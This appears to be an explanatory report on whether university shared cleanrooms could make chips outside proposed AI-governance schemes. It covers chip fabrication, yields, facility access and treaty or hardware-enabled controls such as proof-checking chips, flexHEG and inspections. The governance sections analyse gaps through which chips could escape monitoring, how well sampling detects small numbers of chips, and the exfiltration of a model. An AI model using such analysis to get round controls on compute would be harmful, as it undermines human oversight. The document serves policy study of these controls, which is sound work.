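# University Cleanrooms and Shared Nanofabrication Facilities as a Source of Chips Outside Industrial Oversight

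## How chips are made and what a shared cleanroom is

A shared cleanroom is a filtered-air laboratory whose chip-making tools are open to many trained users, usually for an hourly fee. Universities and national laboratories run them mainly for research and teaching, and many also admit users from outside the host institution, including company engineers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run one in Maryland, the NanoFab, since 2007. NIST says users have built devices there including computer microchips, miniature lasers and neural probes.

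The largest AI models run on many AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and running such models. Chip factories are concentrated in a few places. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, finds that five economies hold nearly 90% of the world's capacity to process wafers. Whoever controls those factories can limit or inspect the chips AI developers get, so some people propose treaties on chip production, or proof-checking hardware, which runs a program only after checking a mathematical proof that the program obeys set rules.

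Such proposals mostly concern big commercial factories. A shared cleanroom has many of the same kinds of tools on a much smaller scale. Whether anyone could use one to make a chip that matters for AI depends on the details of manufacturing.

### From bare wafer to packaged chip

A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc cut from a rod of very pure silicon. Many copies of the chip are made side by side on one wafer, and the area each copy occupies is called a die. Most factories use wafers 300 mm across. A wafer of that size can hold from a few dozen to thousands of dies, according to *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), an explainer written for the lithography-machine maker ASML.

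Making a chip involves repeating a cycle of steps on a silicon wafer. Deposition lays a thin film over the whole wafer, either from gases that react on its surface or from metal vaporised in a vacuum. Lithography then prints a pattern. The operator coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, shines ultraviolet light through a mask that carries the design, and washes away the resist that the light has made soluble. Etching removes the film where the resist is gone. Doping puts impurity atoms into chosen regions of the silicon, giving them a surplus of negative (n-type) or positive (p-type) charge carriers. The Belgian research centre imec says in *How are microchips made?* that the cycle repeats hundreds of times, first to build the transistors and then to add the metal wiring that connects them. Each new pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it.

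Nearly all digital logic uses CMOS, which pairs n-type with p-type transistors so that one blocks current while the other conducts. A circuit at rest therefore draws very little power. Making CMOS takes more steps than making one type of transistor alone, because both types have to work on the same wafer.

After the last wiring layer, technicians test the wafer, saw it into separate dies and seal the dies in packages with connections to the outside. According to Li, the process has thousands of steps and can take more than three months.

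Lithography limits how small the transistors can be. According to Li, the light used ranges in wavelength from 365 nm, for simpler chips, to 13.5 nm, for the finest details. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing with a process node, such as 350 nm or 5 nm, and a smaller number means denser chips. Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that the label once matched both the length of a transistor's gate and half the spacing between neighbouring wires. Each generation cut these by about 30%, which halves the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49). The two dimensions stopped being equal in the mid-1990s. Gates were 70 nm long at the 130 nm node, for example, and 26 nm long at Intel's 22 nm node. Transistor density is a better guide, and at the 7 nm node it is roughly 100 million transistors per square millimetre.

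The 10 nm node is a complete process for making millions or billions of transistors that all work together, so a laboratory does not reach it just by drawing a 10 nm line.

### Inside a shared cleanroom

The NanoFab's managers have written an unusually frank account of running such a place. Liddle, Bowser and colleagues (2020), in *So, You Want to Have a Nanofab?*, put the purchase price of its equipment at about $56 million, plus $8.4 million for installation. The cleanroom covers 1,800 square metres. It has furnaces, deposition systems, etchers and microscopes, and several ways of printing a pattern, which trade speed against detail:

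- Contact aligners press a mask against the wafer, or nearly so, and print features around a micrometre across.
- A stepper projects the mask's pattern through a lens, one patch of the wafer at a time. It is fast and aligns layers accurately. NIST chose a 365 nm model because machines with shorter wavelengths cost more to buy and run.
- Two electron-beam writers draw features down to about 10 nm with no mask at all, but slowly.

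Other shared cleanrooms have finer optical tools. MRFN, a US network of materials-research facilities, lists a 193 nm machine for six-inch wafers.

Shared cleanrooms typically use small wafers. Many entries on Stanford's tool list are for four-inch wafers and loose pieces, and Tohoku University's *Hands-On Access Fabrication Facility* has tools for four-inch and six-inch wafers and some for eight-inch. A four-inch wafer has a ninth of the area of a twelve-inch (300 mm) wafer. NIST moved up to eight-inch wafers, partly because suppliers were ceasing to offer their newest technology for smaller sizes.

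Users mostly do the work themselves. According to NIST, a staff member at the NanoFab must certify each user on each tool before that person may run it alone, and the billing system counts tool time to the minute. At the University of Waterloo in Canada, staff train people one to one on almost every machine (Fitzpatrick, 2025, *Annual update*).

Cleanroom fees are low compared with the cost of the equipment. The University of Oregon (2025) charges its own researchers $35 an hour for cleanroom access and basic tools, outside academics and government $50, and industry $110. NC State's *User Rates* lists hourly fees of $30 to $92 for internal users, depending on the tool, and $120 to $190 for privately funded outside users. Fees like these rarely cover the full cost of running a facility. NIST pays about half of the NanoFab's $9 million annual operating costs. Fees from companies are still important.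 At Waterloo, industrial users logged 18% of the equipment hours in the year to April 2025 and brought in 49% of the equipment revenue.

Such a laboratory differs from a chip factory mainly in the variety of its work. The NanoFab accepts silicon carbide, gallium arsenide, indium phosphide and diamond as well as silicon, and its most heavily booked deposition tools offer about 40 materials. Liddle and colleagues decided against keeping a dedicated CMOS path (a set of tools reserved for ordinary silicon logic) because researchers can order such chips from a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other organisations' designs. Some universities did keep one. In 2001, MIT had a very clean room with a standard 1.25-micrometre CMOS process, separate from its flexible research rooms.

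### The factory runs one recipe

A commercial factory is built to avoid variety. In *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk published by STVP, Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, an Intel executive describes the rule of that name, which requires every Intel factory to have the same equipment, the same recipe and even the same paint. Engineers may not adjust the process locally to improve it, which the executive says "drives a lot of our people nuts". Changes do happen, but slowly. *Semiconductor Fabs III*, written by an engineer, describes proposing a change, getting permission to run test wafers, reviewing the results and, if they are good, asking for approval again before the change applies to every wafer.

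Intel's *How a Fab is Built* (2023) describes a plant that runs every hour of the year, with 1,200 multimillion-dollar tools in a building that costs over $10 billion. The NanoFab bases its hourly rates on a working year of 2,250 hours, about a quarter of a full year. Its full staff is present during weekday day shifts, and one or two people are there until midnight.

A factory has spare machines and maintenance crews to keep wafers moving, while a university may have only one of each important tool. Waterloo's metal etcher, normally among its busiest machines, was out of action for nearly all of the 2025 financial year because of an electrical fault that neither the staff nor the manufacturer could trace. No other university laboratory in southern Ontario had a comparable etcher.

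The standard unit of factory capacity is the wafer start, which is one wafer entering production. OECD's *The chip landscape* compares factories by the maximum number of wafers each can process in a month, converted to eight-inch equivalents, regardless of chip type or how many chips work. Under the Code of Federal Regulations entry *Semiconductor manufacturing capacity*, the US government counts wafer starts per year. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, had capacity for more than 17 million twelve-inch wafers in 2025, or about 32 a minute.

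Liddle and colleagues say that wafer starts and yield do not apply to a research facility like theirs. One user coats a fragment of glass, another spends weeks on a single sensor, and a third comes only to use a microscope. The facility instead counts projects, users and tool hours. These measures make sense for its managers, but anyone who tracks chip-making by wafer starts has no figure to enter for such a laboratory.

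### Why large chips are hard

Yield is the share of finished dies that work. A speck of dust in the wrong place can break a wire or join two that should stay apart, and one such fault can kill a die. Suppose fatal defects land at random, with an average density D, on dies of area A. The average die then collects A × D of them, and the chance that a given die collects none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

Boning (2008), in the MIT lecture course *Control of Manufacturing Processes*, traces the formula to early factory data in which yield fell exponentially as chip size increased. Strictly, A is only the area where a particle would damage the chip, but people often use the area of the whole chip instead.

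This example compares a small die, 5 mm on a side (0.25 square centimetres), with a large one, 26 by 32 mm (8.32 square centimetres). The large die is the biggest pattern that the 193 nm machine on MRFN's list can print in one exposure. The two defect densities below are illustrative assumptions, one for a clean process and one ten times higher for a dirtier process.

| Defects per cm² (assumed) | Small die works | Large die works |
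|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 44% |
| 1 | 78% | 0.02% |

With the dirtier process, the maker of small dies loses about a fifth of the output. The large die has 33 times the area of a small one, and all of it must be free of defects for the die to work. Its A × D is 8.32, and exp(−8.32) is about 0.00024, or one working die in 4,100. A six-inch wafer has room for at most 21 such dies, so the maker would go through nearly 200 wafers for each working one.

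The 0.02% figure is too pessimistic for most real processes. Boning points out that defects tend to cluster, and extra defects on a die that already fails do not lower the yield further. Defect density also varies from wafer to wafer. If it follows an exponential distribution, with many fairly clean wafers and a few very dirty ones, averaging the formula over that distribution gives Y = 1/(1 + A × D). The large die at one defect per square centimetre then has a yield of 11%, and the whole increase comes from the assumption about how defects are distributed. Designers can also raise the yield by adding spare memory cells to replace faulty ones. The formula therefore does not show that a large chip is impossible to make in a dirty room. Someone who needs a single working chip may get it through repeated attempts, though producing thousands would be much harder.

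Dust is only one reason chips are lost. In an example Boning gives, about 30 of 100 chips reach the customer, and the losses include chips that are too slow because their wiring has too much resistance or their transistors are too weak. Misaligned layers can also ruin many dies at once. Avoiding these failures requires a process that gives the same results week after week, which is difficult when other people have used the machine with different materials in between. At the NanoFab, users wrote their own recipes for the etchers, and results became hard to repeat until the staff imposed standard recipes and cleaning steps and required anyone who wanted an exception to show that the standard recipe would not work. The NanoFab accepts less clean air than a leading-edge factory does because yield lost to particles matters little in research and the relaxed standard saves money.

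### What to ask of each facility

How much a laboratory matters for the control of chips depends on how complex a chip people can make there, how many they can make, and who supervises the work.

Chip complexity is best judged from finished, tested circuits. The number of working transistors is a better measure than the finest line a tool can draw. The process node is also useful, as long as one remembers that its name no longer matches a physical dimension on the chip.

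The number of working chips a facility can make is the number of wafers it processes, times the dies on each, times the yield. NIST says its steppers can handle up to 84 wafers an hour. At that rate for 2,250 hours a year, and assuming 20 printed layers per chip, one stepper could pattern about 9,500 wafers, roughly five hours of TSMC's capacity. No shared cleanroom keeps up that rate. Setting up a job on the NanoFab's stepper can take far longer than running it, other users need the machine, and every wafer also has to wait for the etchers and furnaces.

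Shared cleanrooms supervise their users, mostly for practical reasons. The NanoFab's manager has to approve every material and chemical, its main tools stay locked until an authorised user logs in, and its software records who used which machine, for how long and on which project. Liddle and colleagues describe using these records for billing, safety, repairs and planning. The facility also takes proprietary projects at the full-cost rate and lets those customers keep control of the intellectual property. Staff may therefore know rather little about what a finished circuit is for, even if they know a good deal about the user's materials and hours.

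## Proposals to control AI through chip production, and where research facilities fall in them

Some proposals for controlling AI through hardware would build the rules into the chips. Others would have inspectors track chips from the factory to the data centre. Either approach fails if people can make useful chips outside the scheme, so each assumes something about who can make them.

### Chips that check proofs

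*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes proof-checking hardware that requires each program to come with a proof that it obeys the rules. The idea extends proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s for narrower guarantees about software. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can take a huge search, but checking a finished proof is quick. One checker for the Metamath system takes only 300 lines of code. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the program and its proof, as long as people trust the rules and the checker.

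Tegmark and Omohundro want the same kind of check on physical devices. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, pay a laboratory to make it and spread it by drone. Under their scheme, the data centre's chips would not run an uncertified design program, the DNA synthesiser would not start and the drone would not take off. Tegmark and Omohundro would first protect nuclear weapons and dangerous biology laboratories, then AI chips, chip factories and their supply chains.

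A chip without a checker will run any program, so the scheme has to reach everyone who can make a chip powerful enough to do harm. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that it can. They write that chip plants "would not sell GPUs without provable safety checks" (a GPU is the most common type of AI accelerator), and that the law would bind all providers of "sufficiently powerful" hardware, but they don't specify how powerful that is. These rules are written for companies with customers and don't address someone who makes a chip for their own use. Tegmark and Omohundro mention "rogue GPU creation" and would put the machines that make GPUs under the same kind of lock as DNA synthesisers and military drones. They don't explain how such a lock would work on a machine like an etcher, which does the same job whatever circuit is being made.

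*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, describes a less demanding design. A second processor sits beside the AI accelerator in a sealed case and checks each job against rules that governments can update. The rules might limit the size of a training run or require a current licence. If someone opens the case, the device permanently disables itself. According to the memo, this would make chip registries and human inspections unnecessary. But the benefits it lists depend on the mechanism being in all high-performance AI accelerators, and a footnote puts "fab [chip factory] detection and inspection" out of scope, along with the tracing of parts between plants. That limit is fair for a hardware design, but it leaves open how anyone would find accelerators that never had the second processor.

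Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, say the scheme could work without a registry if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, the mechanism blocked every violation, and nobody had reason to worry about chips outside the scheme. They think this is very unlikely in the early years, so they bring back the registry and extend it to chip factories and some manufacturing equipment, with random inspections of both.

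### What the treaty proposals would monitor

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligent AI, has published the full text of a proposed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require monitoring of those above 10²². Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 accelerators (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared building open to inspectors.

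Article VI of the draft covers chip production. A technical body would coordinate monitoring at every facility it finds to be making, or potentially making, AI chips. Monitoring would run from the fabrication of logic and memory through testing, packaging, sale and installation. Where monitoring is not feasible, AI chip production would have to stop. Member states could normally sell chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing for much longer, and a country might join, build up its factories and then leave. The United States and China could also cap the number of AI chips made each year.

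The draft provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites. The two powers must both approve each inspection, and the host country must then open the site within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year, and that limit covers suspected data centres as well as factories.

An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), examines how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance when either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. It proposes tracking chips from the factory onwards because a missing chip is hard to find. Key production sites would register, and firms would record every transfer of components. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and stock audits to confirm that a plant has the capacity it declares and makes nothing unauthorised. The study's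 definition of an AI chip draws on US export controls, which consider a chip's total performance, its performance density and whether the maker markets it for data centres.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) would have inspectors sample chips partway through production to check for the required mechanisms, and record which machines are on site, since these limit what the plant can make. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on silicon wafers and on EUV lithography machines, which use 13.5 nm light, as well as surveillance to detect new factories. Satellite images and electricity readings could confirm that a factory has shut down.

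Two Oxford projects take other approaches. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, place most of the checking in data centres. Under one of their schemes, data centres would have special verification hardware, and a jointly trusted data centre would handle computations that need to stay private. They expect that five years of serious effort would make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, but that rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to check. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, study the factory, mainly the risk of tampering between a chip's design and its completion. They find that no single technique gives enough protection. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and verification by neutral third parties.

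Factory inspection is much closer to being usable than chips that enforce rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for technical readiness. It rates physical inspection, factory monitoring and equipment restrictions as deployable now, while on-chip meters that count operations still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take four more years to spread widely.

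### Where a research line would fall

The treaty proposals are written with commercial factories in mind. Their definitions of covered facilities and chips would mostly determine whether they also apply to research lines, or to pilot lines that make small batches.

| Proposal | What its checks apply to | Position of a research or pilot line |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Facilities making or potentially making AI chips, at 28 nm or finer | Unmentioned in the production article; a separate article restricts research |
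| Scher and Thiergart | Key sites at the supply chain's bottlenecks | Outside, unless the line becomes a bottleneck |
| Aarne and Petrie | Chip factories and some equipment | No minimum size for a factory; negotiators would decide which chips count |
| Harack and colleagues | Mainly data centres | Little direct effect |
| Ilhan and colleagues | Chips, by how critical they are | Would depend on the chip made there |

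The MIRI draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made at the 28 nm node or finer, and AI chips are a subset of advanced chips. An ordinary shared cleanroom has no such process, so it would fall outside Article VI. A research site with industrial tools, such as Albany NanoTech in New York, could well count as "potentially producing" AI chips.

The draft is less clear about equipment. Its definition names lithography, deposition and etching tools, and every shared cleanroom has some of each. But the definition applies only to machines used for AI chips, and it leaves the full list to an unwritten annex. Depending on what the annex lists, a university buying an old stepper from abroad might need no permission, or it might need the consent of both the US and Chinese governments.

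The draft affects universities more directly through Article VIII, which restricts research on topics including "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components". According to the commentary, the ban has to cover new ways of making untracked AI chips. A central body would sort restricted work into controlled research, which it would monitor, and prohibited research, which member states could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish. A laboratory could therefore break the rules by improving a transistor, years before anyone made a working chip from it. Neither article would cover older types of logic chips, even if the laboratory made them all year.

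Inspection methods designed for factories would also need to change. Aarne and Petrie want inspectors to confirm that each registered machine is in its registered building and on its registered production line. But an etcher in a shared cleanroom may serve a sensor project in the morning and an optics project in the afternoon, so it belongs to no production line. Usage records like the NanoFab's would help an inspector trace the users but would not show what circuit was on the wafer.

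A list of machines could also mislead inspectors, because it shows the most that a site might do. A factory operates close to that limit, but a shared cleanroom can fall far short of it, since an electron-beam writer draws much finer lines than the laboratory could ever turn into a complete chip.

### Accelerators and simple controllers

The proposals aim at two kinds of unsanctioned chip. The first is the AI accelerator, which must be made on an advanced node and which developers need in large numbers to train large models. The second is the simple controller that switches a motor or valve on and off in a device such as a drone or DNA synthesiser. If the law required this controller to check a proof before the device could start, a version without the check might need only an old node, and one or two could be enough to do harm.

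Ansari writes that an H100 has 80 billion transistors, while a circuit that checks a digital licence and halts part of a chip if the licence has expired needs about 40,000. A complete controller would also need memory and connections to the outside, so 40,000 is only a guide to scale.

Suppose a laboratory had a 350 nm process, eleven generations behind the 7 nm node. The 7 nm node fits 100 million transistors per square millimetre. If density doubled with each generation, the 350 nm process would fit about 50,000 (100 million divided by 2¹¹). The last row of the table assumes one fatal defect per square centimetre, the higher of the two rates in the earlier yield example.

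| At 350 nm (estimates) | Licence-checking circuit | Circuit with as many transistors as an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 40,000 | 80 billion |
| Area | 0.8 mm² | 1.6 m² |
| Expected fatal defects | 0.008 | 16,000 |

More than 99% of the small circuits would work, and a six-inch wafer has room for roughly 20,000 of them. The large circuit would fill about 90 such wafers. Its maker could avoid the yield problem by splitting it into thousands of separate dies, but the result would be far slower than an H100 and use far more power. It would also need high-bandwidth memory, which only two or three companies supply.

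One accelerator would achieve little. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, where their ban begins. Reaching 10²⁴ in a month would take nearly 400 H100s. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) accordingly proposes that inspectors verify that there are "not many" cutting-edge AI chips at undeclared sites and that few declared chips lack required features.

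Methods that detect large numbers of chips do badly against small ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest close examination of one finished device in every thousand. If a cheat slips *n* altered chips into the supply and inspectors sample a share *p*, the chance that they pick at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each chip has a probability *p* = 0.001 of being sampled, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one chip from a batch of 1,000 altered chips, and a 1% chance for a batch of ten. The sample would not include a chip that someone made elsewhere and never declared.

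In Aarne and Petrie's analysis, breaking rules on AI development takes many compromised devices, breaking rules on how people use a model may take a few, and getting a powerful model out of the protected system may take only one. Their tightest controls therefore apply to the plant that makes the guarantee processor, a second chip that monitors the accelerator. The plant's machines might be locked to the approved design, representatives of each major bloc would be on site, and finished chips would go to randomly chosen test centres. Scher and Thiergart expect this processor to be much simpler than the accelerator, so some of the strictest production oversight in proposals about the most advanced chips would apply to a comparatively simple one.

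### Whether treaties can leave small facilities out

There is a strong case for exempting ordinary shared cleanrooms from controls on AI accelerators. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips for AI. Most AI chips are made with versions of its 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support, and only ASML makes the EUV machines. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors can cover that many sites, but adding every university with an etcher would take a great deal of labour, which Ansari already considers the weak point of physical inspection.

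The proposals also allow small quantities of computing power. The MIRI draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s' worth of chips outside declared buildings, and Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards, some of which are nearly as powerful as data-centre chips. Anyone who wants a few AI chips can buy better ones than a university could make.

This case depends on a supply chain that may change. Ansari warns that a few companies' dominance of advanced manufacturing is ending, perhaps before the enforcement mechanisms are ready. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking EUV machines and other critical parts could prevent secret production for years, but that other ways of making chips might become viable, especially if highly capable AI helps to develop them. A new method would probably appear first in a research laboratory, which is a stronger reason to follow what such laboratories discover,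 as Article VIII of the MIRI draft would do, than to count their wafers.

Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in five years 16 H100s could do what takes about 3,900 today. The draft restricts research on algorithms partly to stop this trend. The trend makes small stocks of modern chips more dangerous, but it helps a laboratory with a 350 nm process much less, because transistors at 350 nm are about 2,000 times less dense than those at 7 nm.

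Simple controllers do not depend on the narrow supply chain of EUV machines, high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's best plants. A treaty that required a proof check in every drone and DNA synthesiser would therefore have to cover chips made on old process nodes, some of which a shared cleanroom could make. But controllers without such a check are already everywhere, and buying one or taking it out of an old appliance would be much easier than making it. Controllers made in cleanrooms would start to matter only if governments had first brought old-node factories and existing stocks under control, which none of the treaty proposals described here attempts.

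Tegmark and Omohundro propose building part of the protection into the device. Sensors would detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys, and fuses or other destructive parts could disable the hardware. If this worked, replacing the controller would not be enough to get a locked synthesiser running, wherever the new chip came from. They list as unsolved the problem of how to prove that such sensors would catch every physically possible attack.

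## Silicon chips made in university cleanrooms: Berkeley's standard process and NIST's part-finished wafers

To make even a simple controller, a shared cleanroom has to take bare silicon through every step to a working circuit. Many users do not need to go that far, because a sensor or a single experimental transistor is enough for their research. A few universities have nevertheless maintained a complete CMOS process and run it on a schedule, as the University of California, Berkeley, was doing by 1994.

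### Berkeley's monthly run

Berkeley called its process a baseline, a standard recipe that the laboratory runs at regular intervals whether or not anyone needs the chips. Its Microfabrication Laboratory served researchers with many different recipes, so a furnace or etcher could drift without anyone noticing until a project failed. *Electrical Testing of a CMOS Baseline Process* (Rodriguez, 1994) describes how the laboratory would catch such drift by making the same wafers every month, measuring them, and using statistics to tell whether the process was still under control and, if not, which part needed attention.

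According to *Baseline*, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), a standard process also gives users a starting point for their own projects, because they can borrow any part of it that already works. HKUST leaves some of the baseline wafer free for users' designs, as Berkeley did. Each patch that Berkeley's stepper printed was about 8 mm on a side and included a free area of about 7 mm for a research group's circuit. Test devices filled the strips between dies, and those strips are destroyed when a saw cuts the dies apart.

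The 1994 process made transistors with 2-micrometre gates on four-inch wafers and connected them with two layers of metal. The metal lines were 3 micrometres wide and 3 micrometres apart, and the holes connecting the layers were 3 micrometres square.

The laboratory could print much finer lines than that. Rodriguez tested the limit with 24 ladder-shaped resistors made of polysilicon, the material of the transistor gates. Each ladder had one more rung than the one before, and each added rung was 0.1 micrometres narrower than the last. An added rung lowers the ladder's resistance only if it survives printing and etching and can carry current. The resistance fell steadily until the rungs were 0.6 micrometres wide, so the narrowest line was less than a third of the width of the smallest transistor that the laboratory could make reliably.

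Other measurements suggest why. On six dies from one wafer, the polysilicon layer was misaligned with the layer beneath it by up to 0.31 micrometres, about half the width of a 0.6-micrometre gate. Metal lines that crossed a bumpy surface had nearly twice the resistance of the same lines on a flat surface, and on one of the six dies the line had broken.

Rodriguez reports no yield for circuits. The laboratory did not yet know its defect density, and the test chip had transistors, resistors and chains of contacts but no complete circuits. Yield can still be estimated from a circuit's area and an assumed defect density. The licence-checking circuit of 40,000 transistors, which would take 0.8 square millimetres at 350 nm, would take about 26 square millimetres at 2 micrometres if area grows with the square of the feature size. That fits easily in Berkeley's free area. At one fatal defect per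 square centimetre, the exponential yield formula predicts that 77% of the copies would work. At ten defects per square centimetre, it predicts 7%. A sample map for the laboratory's automatic tester marks 52 dies on a wafer, so even a 7% yield would leave about four working chips per wafer.

Berkeley later moved the baseline to six-inch wafers and the laboratory to a new building. The old laboratory had supported 86 companies, 76 of them start-ups, according to *Smaller Keeps Getting Bigger*, an article from CITRIS, the research institute that houses the laboratory. The new one had over 350 active members in the 2024 financial year, according to Northwest AI Hub's *UC Berkeley Nanofabrication*. The new laboratory has 18 furnaces for silicon wafers, two electron-beam writers, and steppers that use 365 nm and 248 nm light.

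Students at Berkeley still make transistors from bare wafers. *Lab Report 1* (Hui, Aggarwal and Hsieh, November 2025) describes an NMOS process for a course there. NMOS uses only n-type transistors, which makes it much easier than CMOS, so the course is weak evidence about the baseline. It is unclear whether the monthly CMOS run continues.

### Six weeks for one batch

The fullest account of a university CMOS run comes from a Stanford course. Stanford's *EE410 CMOS Process Documents* (2008) take students from a blank four-inch wafer to finished circuits in six weeks. The process needs seven masks. The first only puts alignment marks in the silicon, and the other six build the circuit:

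1. A furnace grows half a micrometre of oxide over the wafer as insulation. The first circuit mask opens windows in it where the transistors will go.
2. The next mask exposes the areas that will hold n-type transistors. Boron atoms turn the n-type wafer into p-type silicon there, and an hour at 1,000 °C drives them deeper.
3. A thin, very clean oxide grows in the windows, and polysilicon goes on top of it straight away so that no dirt gets in between. A mask then shapes the polysilicon into gates.
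4. A fourth mask lets arsenic into the n-type transistors. The p-type transistors get a dose of boron, which needs no mask. It lands on the whole wafer, but the arsenic dose is five times larger, so the n-type areas stay n-type.
5. A layer of glass covers everything, and a mask opens contact holes through it.
6. Aluminium fills the holes and covers the glass, and the last mask cuts it into wires.

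The furnace steps take about 16 and a half hours in total. Most of the six weeks goes on other things, including the gaps between weekly classes. Students have to clean the wafers before each furnace step, and the standard acid clean alone takes about half an hour. The polysilicon etcher takes wafers one at a time, at five minutes each. The furnace tube needs an overnight clean before the gate oxide. Someone checks the wafers under a microscope at each stage because, according to the instructions, "process problems WILL happen". Students may be able to fix a fault if they find it at once, but if they find it one or two steps later, the whole batch may be lost.

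The wafers also leave the building for ion implantation, in which outside companies fire boron, arsenic and phosphorus atoms into the silicon. Stanford describes this as an ordinary commercial service that even large chip firms buy. The recipe has four rounds of implantation, with laboratory work in between. An implant company needs to know the element, the energy and the dose, but not what the circuit does.

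Stanford's stepper could print lines of 0.35 micrometres, but according to the instructions, the process could produce working 2-micrometre parts only "with care". This gap between the size the stepper could print and the size of working parts is even wider than Berkeley's. The recipe also changed almost every year. In 1999, for example, the instructors lowered the energy of one implant from 200 to 180 kiloelectronvolts because the implanter was unreliable at the higher setting. Intel's Copy Exactly rule is meant to prevent such local adjustments.

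*A quick turnaround device process*, a course presentation by Shulaker and Park at Stanford, later proposed shortening the process by replacing CMOS with NMOS logic, which would draw more power at rest. Its targets were a total time of under five days and a yield of more than 99.9999%. If that yield means one bad transistor in a million, and failures are independent, a circuit of 40,000 transistors would work 96% of the time and a circuit of a million would work 37% of the time, so large circuits are practical only if each transistor is extremely reliable.

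A single transistor takes far less time to make than a CMOS batch. Hacker Fab, an open-source project that builds cheap chip-making equipment for students, timed every step for one device. *HackerFab the opensource semiconductor fab* (2023) gives a total of 585 minutes, including about 240 of hands-on work. Depositing metal takes five hours, more than all the other steps combined. The laboratory cost $70,000. This total time does not apply to CMOS, because Hacker Fab's process has only one diffusion step, while CMOS needs separate doping for each type of transistor.

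### A factory run by students

The Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), in New York State, came closer than Berkeley or Stanford to running a small factory. *A student-run IC factory at RIT* (Gardner, Conners and colleagues, 1989) describes a production line that shared its cleanroom with classes and research. Paid student operators processed the wafers, and about one lot (a batch of wafers that travels together) entered the line each week.

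The line was still running six years later, with about 20 students and a throughput of about 50 lots a year. According to Fuller and Hirschman (1995), in *Improving manufacturing performance at the Rochester Institute of Technology integrated circuit factory*, a lot took about a month, and five lots, or 50 wafers, were in progress at any time. Those figures imply ten wafers per lot, 500 wafers a year, and four students for every lot on the line. TSMC can start 500 larger wafers in about 16 minutes.

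RIT's customers included other universities and a few companies, and most of the products were analogue and digital CMOS circuits. Fuller and Hirschman used an index to measure how consistent each step was, comparing the spread of the results with the permitted range. A score of 1 means that the limits lie three standard deviations from the average, so about one result in 370 falls outside them if the process is well centred. At first no step scored above 1. Several did after the students adopted factory methods such as statistical process control, even though the operators, equipment and processes kept changing.

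RIT went on to develop finer processes. By 2014 it had dropped its original 8-micrometre process, was phasing out a 2-micrometre one, and had versions at 1 and 0.5 micrometres, according to RIT (2014). The 0.5-micrometre process was for test structures and developing new technology. Outside customers could order an older process. RIT's *Services Offered*, a web page since retired, advertises a 2-micrometre process for customers' own designs, with a typical run time of about eight weeks. Customers need a more reliable process than a demonstration does, because they expect a whole circuit to work and not just a few transistors.

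Other universities have offered similar processes. MIT's former 1.25-micrometre line had its own room of about 260 square metres and worked on six-inch wafers, according to MIT. Shanghai Jiao Tong University currently offers a service for wafers of four to eight inches. Its *CMOS Process* describes custom CMOS chips with two metal layers, but does not state a process node or a volume. The university also helps users develop individual parts of a process, including strain engineering, which speeds up transistors by stretching or squeezing the silicon. Industry adopted that technique at around the 90 nm node, but a laboratory can study it without a complete 90 nm process, so offering it is little evidence of which chips the line can finish.

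| Line | Feature size | Metal layers | Wafers | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 1994 | 2 µm | 2 | 4-inch | Not stated; one run a month |
| MIT, 2001 | 1.25 µm | Not stated | 6-inch | Not stated |
| Stanford course, 2008 | 2 µm | 1 | 4-inch | 6 weeks |
| RIT customer service | 2 µm | 2 | Not stated | About 8 weeks |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong | Not stated | 2 | 4- to 8-inch | Not stated |

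An undergraduate club at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC) runs a multi-project wafer service, in which many people's designs share one wafer, and accepts designs from outside the university. The first run, scheduled for spring 2025 with a design deadline of 7 April and finished wafers due on 9 May, was for tiny mechanical devices with a single structural layer of silicon. The club promised a CMOS run for the autumn but listed its design deadline, completion date and shipping date as "TBD". Going from one structural layer to CMOS is a big step, and the announcement is not yet evidence that the club has made CMOS chips.

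### Why the finest tool is the slowest

None of these fabrication lines made features close to the 10 nm width that an electron-beam writer can draw. Alignment, yield and writing speed are part of the reason.

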